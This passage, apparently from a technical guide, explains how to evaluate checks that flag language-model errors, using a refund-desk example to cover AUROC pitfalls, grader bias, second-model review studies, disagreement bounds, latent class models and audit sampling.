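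The method also can't detect an error that the second model shares. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B had almost the same accuracy on trivia questions with a supporting text. With Qwen checking Mistral, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.847. At the refund desk, a second model that also counts the purchase day as day one would assign a higher probability to 1 March, the wrong date, than to the right one, so the check would rank the correct answer as more suspect.

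## Testing the check on questions with known answers

Labelled pairs can show whether the comparator works, but not how many errors the whole check catches. To measure that, the refund desk needs a larger and more careful version of its trial on 100 requests with known answers.

### Choosing the requests and counting the results

The requests should be a random sample of the desk's recent work. A set of difficult cases would produce more errors to count, but it would distort the results. In the desk's first trial, 10 of the 100 answers were wrong. The check flagged 60% of the wrong answers and 9% of the right ones, so 6 of its 14 alarms (43%) were real errors. If half the answers had been wrong, the same check would have flagged 30 wrong answers and about 4 right ones, making 87% of its alarms real errors. A reviewer who relied on the 87% figure would find far more false alarms among the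 live cases than expected.

Someone should work out the correct answers before seeing what the models wrote, because a tired clerk who sees that both models answered 1 March can easily accept the date as correct. The test requests must not contain the answers either. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) cites earlier work that found answers included in the requests of several widely used test sets, where a very simple text-comparison method scored almost perfectly. A desk that takes its sample from old email threads has to remove the clerk's replies first, since they may contain the answers.

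The test should measure how many of the first model's errors the check caught, how many right answers it flagged, how many wrong answers the desk would still have acted on, and what share of answers was handled automatically. Each figure needs a margin of error. If the check catches 75 of 100 errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 66% to 82%.

The *bootstrap* gives such a margin for any of these figures. From 1,000 tested requests, a program draws 1,000 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the figure. It repeats this a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two checks, it uses the same draws for both, so a lucky run of easy requests helps them equally. Each draw must keep all the runs of a request together, because running 100 requests three times doesn't produce 300 independent results. Chejarla did the equivalent for his eight models,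 which had all answered the same questions.

### Why AUROC alone misleads

Many studies sum up a check in one AUROC figure. *OpenHalDet* (2026), for example, uses AUROC to rank 16 methods of detecting *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as fact, and reports their running time separately. But two checks with the same AUROC can be very different to work with. Suppose that the first model gets 100 of 1,000 requests wrong:

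| | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 60 | 95 |
| Errors still acted on | 40 | 5 |
| False alarms | 80 | 395 |
| Automated share | 86% | 51% |
| AUROC | 0.756 | 0.756 |

A refund desk would probably choose check A and a hospital pharmacy check B. AUROC can't help either of them choose.

For a check that produces a score, AUROC summarizes performance across every possible cut-off, including many nobody would use. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) gives an extreme example from programs that look for malicious instructions hidden in text. One detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.82, but it caught only 0.5% of attacks when the cut-off was set to flag 1% of harmless texts. A language model acting as a judge had an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 57.4% at the same false-alarm rate.

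Mixing easy and hard requests can also inflate AUROC. In the leap-day example, the first model was wrong on 20 of 800 routine requests and 80 of 200 awkward ones. A rule that flags every awkward request, without looking at any answer, catches 80 of the 100 errors but also flags 120 of the 900 right answers. Its AUROC is 0.83, slightly above the 0.819 of Chejarla's two-model check. The rule may still be useful, but it doesn't need a second model. Chejarla avoided this problem by calculating AUROC separately for each model on each set of questions and then averaging.

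An average can hide a check that works badly for one type of request, so the desk should also look at each type separately. AUROC also doesn't distinguish trivial errors from expensive ones. Two checks that each miss one error get the same score, even if one error involves a €5 refund and the other a €5,000 refund. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that this limitation applies to any measure that uses only the order in which a method ranks right and wrong answers.

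The error rate at a particular workload is more informative. *SpanUQ* (2026), which scores short passages of a model's text, reports that rejecting the most suspect 20% of passages reduced the error rate, as judged by people, from 18.6% to 10.5% among those that remained. A desk that chooses its cut-off from such figures should test it on other requests, because a cut-off that suits one sample may do worse on the next. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures this by setting a cut-off for a target error rate and recording how far the error rate on the test data is from the target.

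### Which answer to grade

AUROC can fall even when a system improves. When Chejarla settled disagreements by a vote among further samples, the system gave fewer wrong answers, but its AUROC fell from 0.819 to 0.807. Many of the corrected answers kept the scores that had marked the original answers as likely wrong, so they now counted as false alarms. When Chejarla instead graded the scores on whether the first model's original answer was right, the AUROC was 0.832.

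If a voting method and a two-model check are each graded on their own answer, their AUROC figures measure how well they detect different errors. Suppose the first model's stored answer is 2 March, which is correct. The voting method samples both models again, and the first gives 1 March while the second gives 2 March. If the method breaks ties in favour of the first model, it returns 1 March. The disagreement is then a correct warning about the method's answer but a false alarm about the stored one.

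The choice of which answer to grade can change the ranking of methods. For semantic entropy computed on one sample from each model, the AUROC was 0.842 when Chejarla graded the method's own answer and 0.785 when he graded the first model's stored answer. The two-model check had an AUROC of 0.819, so it ranks above semantic entropy only when the stored answer is graded.

The desk should therefore grade whichever answer it would send to the customer. If it is willing to use a vote, it should count the vote's higher accuracy as an advantage. Chejarla's three-answer procedure and a vote over five samples from two models both had an AUROC of 0.852. But when each method handled 84% of the questions automatically, 11.6% of the procedure's automated answers were wrong, compared with 10.8% of the vote's.

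### Baselines at equal cost

A second model costs money, so a fair test compares it with other ways to spend the same amount. The simplest alternative is to run the first model again, which shows whether the benefit comes from having another model or just another answer. Repeated sampling can be a strong baseline. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which a model criticises and revises its own work, on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Both did worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens.

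A better prompt may be cheaper still. If many errors come from counting the purchase day as day one, one sentence in the prompt could prevent most of them, including cases where both models give the same wrong answer, which no comparison can detect. The prompt needn't be elaborate. *Sample More, Reflect Less* cites a study of eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice tests, in which plain prompts usually did at least as well as more complicated ones.

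A single stronger model is often the hardest baseline to beat. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) studies groups of models that process images and text, and measures each group's gain over its best single member, chosen separately for every dataset. For the refund desk, the comparison must include the reviewer's time. The desk's check leaves 4 wrong answers per 100 requests and sends 14 requests to review. A stronger model that makes only 3 errors per 100 would be better even without reviews. If it makes 6, a fair comparison also sends 14 of its answers to review, choosing those with the lowest stated confidence. If those reviews catch at least 3 of the 6 errors, the stronger model is still a better choice than the check.

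### A worked case: Song's study of second-model review

Song (2026) made several of these comparisons in *When Does a Second Model Help?* The study is a single-author preprint, and it tests review, where the second model reads a finished text and lists its errors, instead of answer comparison. The results therefore can't show how well a two-model check works, but the experiment illustrates most of the difficulties in testing one.

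According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors, such as a false fact, a contradiction or a missing function, were then planted in each text, 150 in all. Every text went through ten types of review, three times each, for a total of 900 sessions. In four types, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its own texts. In the other six, the reviewer was GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, with or without the original request.

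| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with the request | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4, text only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Same model, fresh session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same model, original session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the request | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
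| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the request | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Same model, new session, with the request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same model, second pass in the original session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

(Song calculated F1 for each session and then averaged, so it doesn't follow exactly from the other two columns.)

The best outside reviewer scored 32.3%, and a fresh session of the same model scored 28.6%. The difference was not statistically significant, but 30 texts may be too few to detect a modest difference. Only the second pass in the original session differed significantly from the fresh session, and it did worse.

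Pairs of reviews gave a clearer result. One review by the same model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by the same model found 64 (42.7%), a difference of 14 percentage points (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0). But the mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 texts without a failed session, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without this baseline, Song could have attributed the gain to combining different models, when it may have come mostly from using a better reviewer.

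The comparison of pairs also counts only the errors found, not the false alarms. A pair that reports more problems will usually have more of both. Song saw signs of this when repeating the comparison with published data from another test, ReaLMistake. Mixing models raised both recall and false alarms for one model's answers and lowered both for another's. Overall, the mixed pair's recall was only 0.5 points higher, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2.

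The results varied widely between runs. In three fresh-session runs, the same model found 56, 37 and 29 of the same 150 errors. Song's main comparison used the first run. Pairs formed from other runs gave lower totals, as low as 44.7% for mixed pairs and 30.0% for same-model pairs. Song had earlier reported that a fresh session was significantly better than review in the original session, but that test also used only the first run. In the new analysis, which uses all the valid runs, the difference is not significant.

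### Common flaws in tests of this kind

Song acknowledges several weaknesses in the study that are common in tests of second models. One is that the outside reviewers differed from the original model in ability as well as in origin. GPT-5.4 also ran in different software with different built-in instructions. To separate ability from independence, a test can have models A and B answer the same requests, then have a new run of each model check both sets of answers. If B is simply the better checker, it will catch more errors than A in both sets. If the difference between the models itself helps, each will tend to catch more of the other's errors than of its own.

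Another problem is that planted errors are often easier to detect than natural ones. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that a trained detector reached an F1 of 99.6% on false answers that a model had been told to produce. Its F1 was only 66% to 69% on two sets of errors that models had made without being told to.

Planted errors are nearly useless for testing a two-model check. If a tester changes the first model's answer from 2 March to 9 March, the second model is unlikely to give 9 March too, so the check will catch almost every planted error. The errors that matter most are the ones both models are prone to make, and testers can learn how common these are only from mistakes the models make on their own.

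Song's test counted a real defect as a false alarm if nobody had planted it. Outside reviewers accumulated 1,995 "false" findings, and Song did not check by hand how many were real. Some clearly weren't. A rough keyword classification found 136 complaints that a feature or tool did not exist, probably because the reviewer's training data did not cover it. A refund desk has the same problem if its answer key contains mistakes. It should have someone recheck a sample of the alarms that the key marks as false, as well as some answers that raised no alarm, because correcting the key only where the check raised an alarm would make the check look better than it is.

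Song's program for matching reviewers' findings to the planted errors may also have been unfair. It gave points for the right line number, shared keywords and the right type of error. The right line number alone was enough for a match, so a reviewer could get credit for a different complaint about the same line. The error descriptions were in Korean, while 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English. Those reviews were less likely to share keywords with the descriptions, which may have lowered the same-model pair's scores. Nobody compared the program's decisions with a person's.

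Fourteen sessions with outside models crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output. Song first scored them as reviews that found nothing, then excluded them. Eight came from Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewing only the text, and excluding them raised that reviewer's F1 from 24.6% to 27.0%. Neither method suits a two-model check, so the desk should count such failures as escalations and report them separately.

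Song also removed a whole run of reviews by the same model. In that run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been the model's unedited output. The desk's stored record of raw replies makes such problems much easier to detect.

### When the grader favours the method under test

A program can reliably compare a date with an answer key, but grading free text requires recognising a correct answer in different words. Most studies use an automatic comparator for this, so the test depends on the same kind of judgement as the check itself. If the comparator and the check make the same mistakes, the check can look better than it is.

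In the desk's trial on 100 requests, three of the eight false alarms came from wording. Suppose that in those three cases the first model wrote 2026-03-02, while the second model and the answer key both had 2 March 2026. If the desk grades with its own comparator, it will mark all three answers wrong, and the three false alarms become three detected errors:

| | Correct grading | Grading with the same comparator |
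|---|---|---|
| First model's errors | 10 | 13 |
| Errors caught | 6 | 9 |
| False alarms | 8 | 5 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.82 |

A fault in the check's comparator has raised its score, although the check hasn't changed. The opposite fault hides errors. If the comparator treats 1 March and 2 March as the same date, it won't report the disagreement, and the grader will mark the wrong date as right.

Random grading mistakes are less dangerous. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that if a grader reverses each verdict with probability $p$, whatever the answer, then

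$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-2p)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + p$$

With $p = 0.1$, a true AUROC of 0.82 becomes about 0.76. Every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5, and the order of the methods stays the same. The formula is exact only if right and wrong answers are equally common. If 10% of the answers are wrong, half of the answers the grader marks wrong are actually right, and the measured AUROC falls to about 0.66.

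Real graders make systematic mistakes. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared a language model's grades with human ones and found 95.3% agreement. The model missed 0.46% of the wrong answers but marked 8.5% of the right ones as wrong, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, a grader with these error rates would mark about 176 as wrong, including about 76 that were right. A check that flags hedged wording would flag many of those right answers and get credit for catching errors.

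The test also needs a rule for labelling refusals. *CHORD* (2026) groups them with correct answers, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) treats them as hallucinations. A method that is good at detecting refusals would therefore look better in the second study than in the first.

### Answer length as a source of bias

The best-documented bias that a grader and a detection method can share is a bias related to answer length. ROUGE-L, a common grader, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common and scores how much of each text it covers. If the correct answer is "2 March 2026", the wrong answer "1 March 2026" scores 0.67, while a correct 18-word sentence ending in "2 March 2026" scores 0.29. Some studies use a cut-off of 0.3, which would accept the wrong date and reject the correct sentence.

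Some detection methods penalise length too. One simple method multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and treats a low product as a warning. Every probability is below 1, so longer answers tend to look more suspect. If ROUGE also marks long answers wrong, the method appears to detect errors when it is partly detecting length.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detection methods with seven graders, on four models and four datasets. The ranking of the methods changed with the grader. Using an answer's length as the warning score was competitive when the grader compared words or embeddings, but came last when the grader was a language model. On 450 answers that people had also rated, the language-model graders agreed best with the human ratings.

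*The Illusion of Progress* measured how much the choice of grader matters by replacing ROUGE with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. In the worst case, the AUROC of a method based on the model's own perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584, on answers by Mistral 7B to NQ-Open questions. The paper calls this a drop of 45.9%, but that divides by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy fell from 0.836 to 0.729 on the same answers, but rose from 0.769 to 0.832 for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA.

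Three people also rated 200 of the answers. Their verdicts matched 40% of ROUGE's assignments to the target class and 74% of GPT-4o-mini's. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini disagreed, so it probably exaggerates how often ROUGE is wrong in general. In a simpler experiment, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times raised the ROUGE-based AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964, even though this adds no information.

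Length may still help predict errors. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, not far below semantic entropy's 0.773 and 0.732. Santilli and colleagues used the length of a single answer, which may explain why their result seems to conflict with this one. In *The Illusion of Progress*, single-answer length scored only 0.671 for Llama, lower than every other method in the comparison. Since length takes almost no computation to measure, it is a useful baseline for any check on free text.

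Researchers can also easily make a method look good, even unintentionally, through their choice of grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested a method that judges an answer by its least likely token. It ranked among the top three methods on 12.5% of their datasets when they averaged over several language-model graders, and on 50% when they picked the most favourable grader. They recommend using tasks whose answers can be checked exactly, such as mathematics or code. Where that isn't possible, they suggest calculating the score separately with several graders and averaging the results. Averaging over four graders roughly halved the random variation in the scores.

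Averaging grades can't remove a bias that all the graders share, so a person still needs to check some of them. A grader should also be a different model from the two in the check. Santilli and colleagues warn that a model used both as a grader and as part of the method may make the same mistakes in both roles.

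## Estimating errors when no correct answers are available

Working out correct answers takes time, so the desk may have none when it starts handling a new kind of request. It still has a record of how often the two models agree. That record can prove that errors exist, but to estimate an error rate from it, the desk needs to either assume something about how the models fail or have a person check some of the answers.

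### What a disagreement rate proves

Suppose that every question has exactly one correct answer and that the comparator makes no mistakes. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the two models' error rates, and let $d$ be the share of requests on which their answers differ. Whenever two answers differ, at least one of them is wrong, so there can't be more disagreements than errors by the two models together:

$$e_1 + e_2 \ge d$$

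At least one model must therefore have an error rate of $d/2$ or more.

The two rates also can't be very far apart. For the first model to be wrong more often than the second, it must be wrong on some requests that the second got right, and the answers differ on all of those. The same holds the other way round, so

$$|e_1 - e_2| \le d$$

If the models disagree on 12% of requests, their error rates add up to at least 12%, at least one model is wrong on 6% or more, and the rates are at most 12 percentage points apart. The first model might be perfect and the second wrong on 12% of requests, or the reverse. Agreement sets no upper limit on errors, because both models might be wrong every time, with the same wrong date on 88% of requests and different wrong dates on the other 12%.

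If the desk already knows one model's error rate, it can set an upper limit on the other's. If the second model is wrong on 5% of requests and the two disagree on 12%, the first model's error rate must be between 7% and 17%. This helps a desk that is considering a new model and has a well-tested old one to compare it with.

The comparator's mistakes weaken the argument. In the desk's trial on 100 requests, the comparator reported 14 disagreements, but three were only differences in wording. The other 11 prove that the two models' error rates add up to at least 11%, and the true total was 21%. If a comparator marks enough equivalent answers as different, the disagreements can suggest errors that neither model made. The same can happen when questions have several correct answers.

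### Disagreement between programs

In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to programs. They have one model write several programs for the same task, and they run these programs on the same inputs. *Incoherence* is the probability that two of the programs, chosen at random, return different outputs for a random input. The error is the probability that one randomly chosen program returns a wrong output for a random input. Both programs come from the same model and have the same expected error rate, so incoherence can be at most twice the error.

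Researchers tested 16 models on 590 Python tasks from two public test sets, MBPP and HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and a tool generated 1,000 inputs by altering existing test inputs. Reference programs supplied the correct outputs for scoring. For the average model, disagreement among its programs exposed 69% of the MBPP tasks with some wrong outputs and 66% of those in HumanEval.

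The lower bound was far below the actual error rate. On MBPP, average incoherence was 12.0%, so the average error had to be at least 6.0%, but it was actually 30.1%. On HumanEval, the bound was 2.8% and the actual error was 10.5%. Even on the MBPP tasks where the programs never disagreed, 18.7% of the outputs were wrong on average.

The number of disagreements also depends on how many programs the model generates and at what temperature. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task exposed 40% of the faulty tasks, ten exposed 72%, and fifty exposed 81%. Fifty cost about five times as much as ten. In another test, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased the share of faulty tasks exposed from 54% to 81%. A low disagreement rate may therefore mean only that the settings left the model little room to vary its answers.

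Ranking the models by how many tasks produced no disagreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by correct programs, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. Valentin and colleagues conclude that a test without known answers can reliably replace one with them, but that goes too far, because a model that wrote the same wrong program every time would have no incoherence and would rank first. Their own data show a mild case of this on MBPP, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had lower average incoherence than GPT-4o (10.0% against 11.2%) but a higher average error (29.6% against 27.7%). The ranking may work well for comparing current models under the same settings, but it would become unreliable if developers began training models to score well on it.

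### Contradictory forecasts

Forecasts are an extreme case, because nobody can know the correct answer until the event happens. But we can still check whether a model's answers to related questions are logically consistent. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one of those figures must be wrong.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure such contradictions by how much a bettor could win for certain by betting against the model. In one example, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the neighbouring range and 81.67% for the two ranges together, although the first two figures add up to 78.33%. A bettor who buys a third of a unit of each separate range and sells a third of a unit of the combined one gains about 1.1% of the total stake, whatever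 the stock does. The same figure is a lower bound on the error, since at least one of the three probabilities must be off by 1.1 percentage points or more.

Across 15 models, those with more coherent forecasts tended to make more accurate ones, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the models differed in coherence by a factor of about 100 and only slightly in accuracy, so a much more coherent model may be only slightly more accurate.

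The relationship between consistency and accuracy also depends on which rule the test uses. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tried ten rules and compared each model's violations with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and what happened. One rule requires the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. Another rule requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. Its violations had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 on the same two sets, so the more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate on the news questions.

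Consistent forecasts can also be worthless. A model that answers 50% to every question satisfies the rule about opposites. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

Removing contradictions does not necessarily make forecasts more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, they followed those rules more closely but did not reliably become more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives one reason, which is that a simple correction may improve one forecast while making a related one worse. It recommends also using the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast. Training on real outcomes seems to work better. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which such training reduced contradictions even though consistency was not the goal.

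The refund desk can apply the same idea to a single model by asking for the last refund date and, in a separate request, whether a claim on 2 March would be too late. If the model answers "2 March" and "yes", one answer is wrong. If it answers "1 March" and "yes", the answers are consistent but both wrong.

### Estimating error rates from patterns of agreement

Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem with diseases that have no perfect test. They often use *latent class models*, which treat the patient's true condition as a hidden variable and estimate the error rates that best explain how often each combination of test results occurs.

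Suppose, as a simple case, that two models each answer yes or no to whether a customer is entitled to a refund. There are four combinations of answers (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no), and their shares add up to 100%, so the data give only three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns: the share of customers who are entitled, each model's accuracy on customers who are entitled, and each model's accuracy on those who aren't.

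Three numbers can't determine five unknowns, so different explanations may fit equally well. Suppose half the customers are entitled. Both models answer yes in 41% of cases and both answer no in 41%. Only the first answers yes in 9%, and only the second does in the remaining 9%. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would produce these figures. So would a perfect first model and a second model that is right 82% of the time.

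In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that a second population can supply the missing information. It adds three free numbers but only one unknown, the share of "yes" cases in that population, which makes six numbers for six unknowns. Suppose 80% of customers in a second group are entitled. If both models were 90% accurate, the first would again answer yes and the second no in 9% of cases, with the reverse in another 9%. If the first model were perfect and the second right 82% of the time, those shares would be 14.4% and 3.6%, so the desk could tell the two explanations apart. This works only if the models are equally accurate in both groups, which is doubtful if one group's requests are harder.

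Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene had published another solution in 1979, which uses more raters. Three raters produce eight combinations of answers and therefore seven free numbers, for seven unknowns. If $\pi$ is the share of cases in which "yes" is correct, $a_j$ is rater $j$'s accuracy on those cases and $b_j$ is its accuracy on the others, the probability of a particular combination of answers is

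$$\pi\prod_j a_j^{t_j}(1-a_j)^{1-t_j} + (1-\pi)\prod_j b_j^{1-t_j}(1-b_j)^{t_j}$$

where $t_j$ is 1 if rater $j$ answers yes and 0 if it answers no. These equations always have a mirror-image solution that exchanges the two conditions and turns accurate raters into inaccurate ones. The analyst has to choose between them, usually by assuming that the raters do better than chance.

### When the errors are not independent

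Both methods assume that the raters' errors are independent once the true answer is known. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two reasons why this assumption often fails in medicine. Different tests may measure the same substance in the blood, and all the tests may be less accurate for some patients because of how severe their disease is. Language models' errors correlate for similar reasons, since the models share training text and some questions are harder for all of them.

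Even separate samples from one model can be wrong together because the model favors a particular wrong answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, simulated samples that were independent of one another but kept the model's preference for a particular wrong answer to each question. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement they had observed when most of GPT-4.1's samples were wrong, and nearly all of it for five open-weight models.

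Ignoring such dependence can make models look much better than they are. Suppose that two equally accurate models disagree on 12% of yes/no questions, and that each is as accurate on "yes" cases as on "no" cases. If their errors were independent, then

$$2e(1-e) = 0.12$$

which gives an error rate of 6.4%. But the models would also disagree on 12% of questions if each were wrong on 10%, including 4% on which both were wrong. In that case the estimate would miss more than a third of each model's errors.

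Adding dependence between the models' errors to the equations again leaves more unknowns than the data can determine. With two models and two populations, one extra term for "yes" cases and one for "no" cases bring the total to eight unknowns, but the data provide only six independent numbers. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) explain in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that the data then contain too little information for a unique estimate. An analyst can add outside information, such as a plausible range for one test's accuracy, as *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* does, but the result then depends partly on that range.

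Adding more raters doesn't necessarily make the estimated error rates reliable. In 2004, Paul Albert and Lori Dodd showed that models that assume different forms of dependence can fit the same data almost equally well but give different estimates of accuracy. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reviews this work and reports that with ten or fewer tests, it is usually very difficult to tell statistically which form of dependence is right. A good fit is therefore poor evidence that the estimated error rates are correct.

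Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, tested such methods on simulated patients whose true condition they knew. One simulation was based on tuberculosis in children, where three laboratory tests tend to turn positive together in children who carry more bacteria. Methods that accounted for the correct dependencies did substantially better than those that assumed the tests were independent. But when the researchers didn't specify which tests were dependent, the method often failed to reach an answer if the pattern of dependence was complex. A desk using this method would need to know in advance which models share errors, which is largely what it is trying to find out.

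### Algebraic evaluation

Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel argues that such estimates can be useful because they sometimes reveal that their own assumptions are wrong. His software package, NTQR, solves the equations for three raters exactly instead of searching for the best fit. In an early demonstration, NTQR's *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs* uses 281 arithmetic solutions written by Google's PaLM 2. Three other models judged whether each solution was wrong, and the package estimated their accuracy from the pattern of their votes:

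| Judge | Wrong solutions recognised, true | Estimated | Right solutions recognised, true | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 8.9% | 8.0% | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Mistral Large | 11.0% | 13.4% | 97.7% | 103.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.0% | 92.8% | 47.7% | 49.6% |

The estimates are close to the true values, even though the method had no correct answers to work from. One estimate is impossible, since no judge can recognise 103.6% of the right solutions, and this shows that the judges' errors were not exactly independent in this sample. A majority vote gives no such sign of a problem, and here it marked only 16% of the solutions as wrong when 84% were.

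The demonstration has several limits. The equations had two mirror-image solutions, and Corrada-Emmanuel chose the one he knew to be closer to the truth. Anyone without correct answers would have to assume which one was closer. The method also estimated the share of wrong solutions at 77.6%, nearly seven percentage points too low. The judges' errors were almost uncorrelated, which is unusual for capable models.

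An impossible estimate shows that the errors aren't independent. But dependent errors can also produce a plausible estimate, such as the false 6.4% in the example with 12% disagreement, so a plausible estimate doesn't confirm independence.

### The bias from checking only disagreements

When a desk escalates every disagreement, its reviewers soon work out many correct answers. If the desk uses these reviews to estimate the first model's error rate and counts every unreviewed answer as right, the estimate can be too low, because it leaves out cases where both models gave the same wrong answer. In a similar practice called *discrepant analysis*, medical researchers compare a new test with an established one and apply a more reliable test only to the samples on which the two disagree.

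The resulting estimate is too low whenever both models give the same wrong answer. In Chejarla's tests, 23.6% of the first models' answers were wrong, but someone who reviewed only the escalated cases would find errors in 17.7% of all answers. The other 5.9% were wrong answers that the second model repeated.

The size of the bias depends on the check. Reviewing the disagreements would have given an error rate of 12.2% with a second run of the same model as the check, 19.8% with another model and another prompt, and 20.8% with four answers. The first model's answers were the same in every case. A desk that switched to a second model more like its first would measure a lower error rate and might conclude that its service had improved.

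The bias also makes the second model look more accurate than it is. In the desk's trial, the first model was wrong on 10 of 100 requests and the second on 11. A reviewer who checked only the disagreements would find 6 of the first model's errors and 7 of the second's.

It can also distort attempts to fix the models. If the desk improves its prompt by studying reviewed cases, it will learn nothing about the wrong answers that both models share.

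### Auditing the agreed answers

To estimate how many errors the comparison misses, a person can check a random sample of the answers on which the models agree. Suppose the desk handles 10,000 requests and the models agree on 8,800. A clerk works out the correct date for 400 of these, chosen at random, and finds 8 errors. That 2% error rate suggests that about 176 of the 8,800 answers are wrong.

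With only 8 errors to go on, this estimate is rough. If $\hat p$ is the share of errors in a sample of $n$, the *Wilson interval* gives a range of plausible values for the true share:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.96. The interval here runs from 1.02% to 3.90%, or roughly 90 to 343 undetected errors. If the clerk audited 1,600 answers and found 32 errors, the estimate would still be 176 undetected errors, but the interval would narrow to 125 to 247.

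The desk can now estimate the first model's overall error rate. If reviewers found it wrong in 700 of the 1,200 disagreements, it made about 876 errors in 10,000 answers, or 8.8%, with a range of 7.9% to 10.4%. Without the audit, the desk would have put the rate at 7.0%. The 400 audited answers add a third to the number of cases that people have to check.

An audit can find no errors even when some exist. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ answers is $(1-p)^n$. For 300 answers, this chance is 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so finding no errors in 300 answers is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 1%, or about 88 errors among 8,800 agreed answers.

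Valentin and colleagues use the same calculation to decide how many comparisons they need. After 299 comparisons without a disagreement, they can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is at most 1%. However many comparisons they make, they get an upper limit only on the disagreement rate. An audit can give an upper limit on the error rate because the clerk compares the answers with the truth.

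The desk may want to check a larger share of the awkward requests, such as those with large refunds or periods that run past a leap day. It must then estimate the errors in each group separately. Suppose that 800 of the agreed requests are awkward and 8,000 are routine, and the clerk checks 200 of each. If the clerk finds ten errors among the awkward ones and one among the routine ones, the estimate is 40 errors in each group, or 80 in total. Treating all 400 as one random sample would give 242, because the awkward requests make up half the sample but only about a tenth of all the agreed requests.

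### Correcting automatic grades with a small sample

If a language model grades the answers, people can measure its bias on a small random sample and correct for it. In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a general version of this method, called *prediction-powered inference*.

Let $f$ be the automatic grade of an answer and $y$ the correct grade, with 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the grader has assessed $N$ answers and people have checked another $n$, which the grader has assessed too, the corrected error rate is

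$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

The first part is the error rate according to the grader, and the second is the average correction that people had to make.

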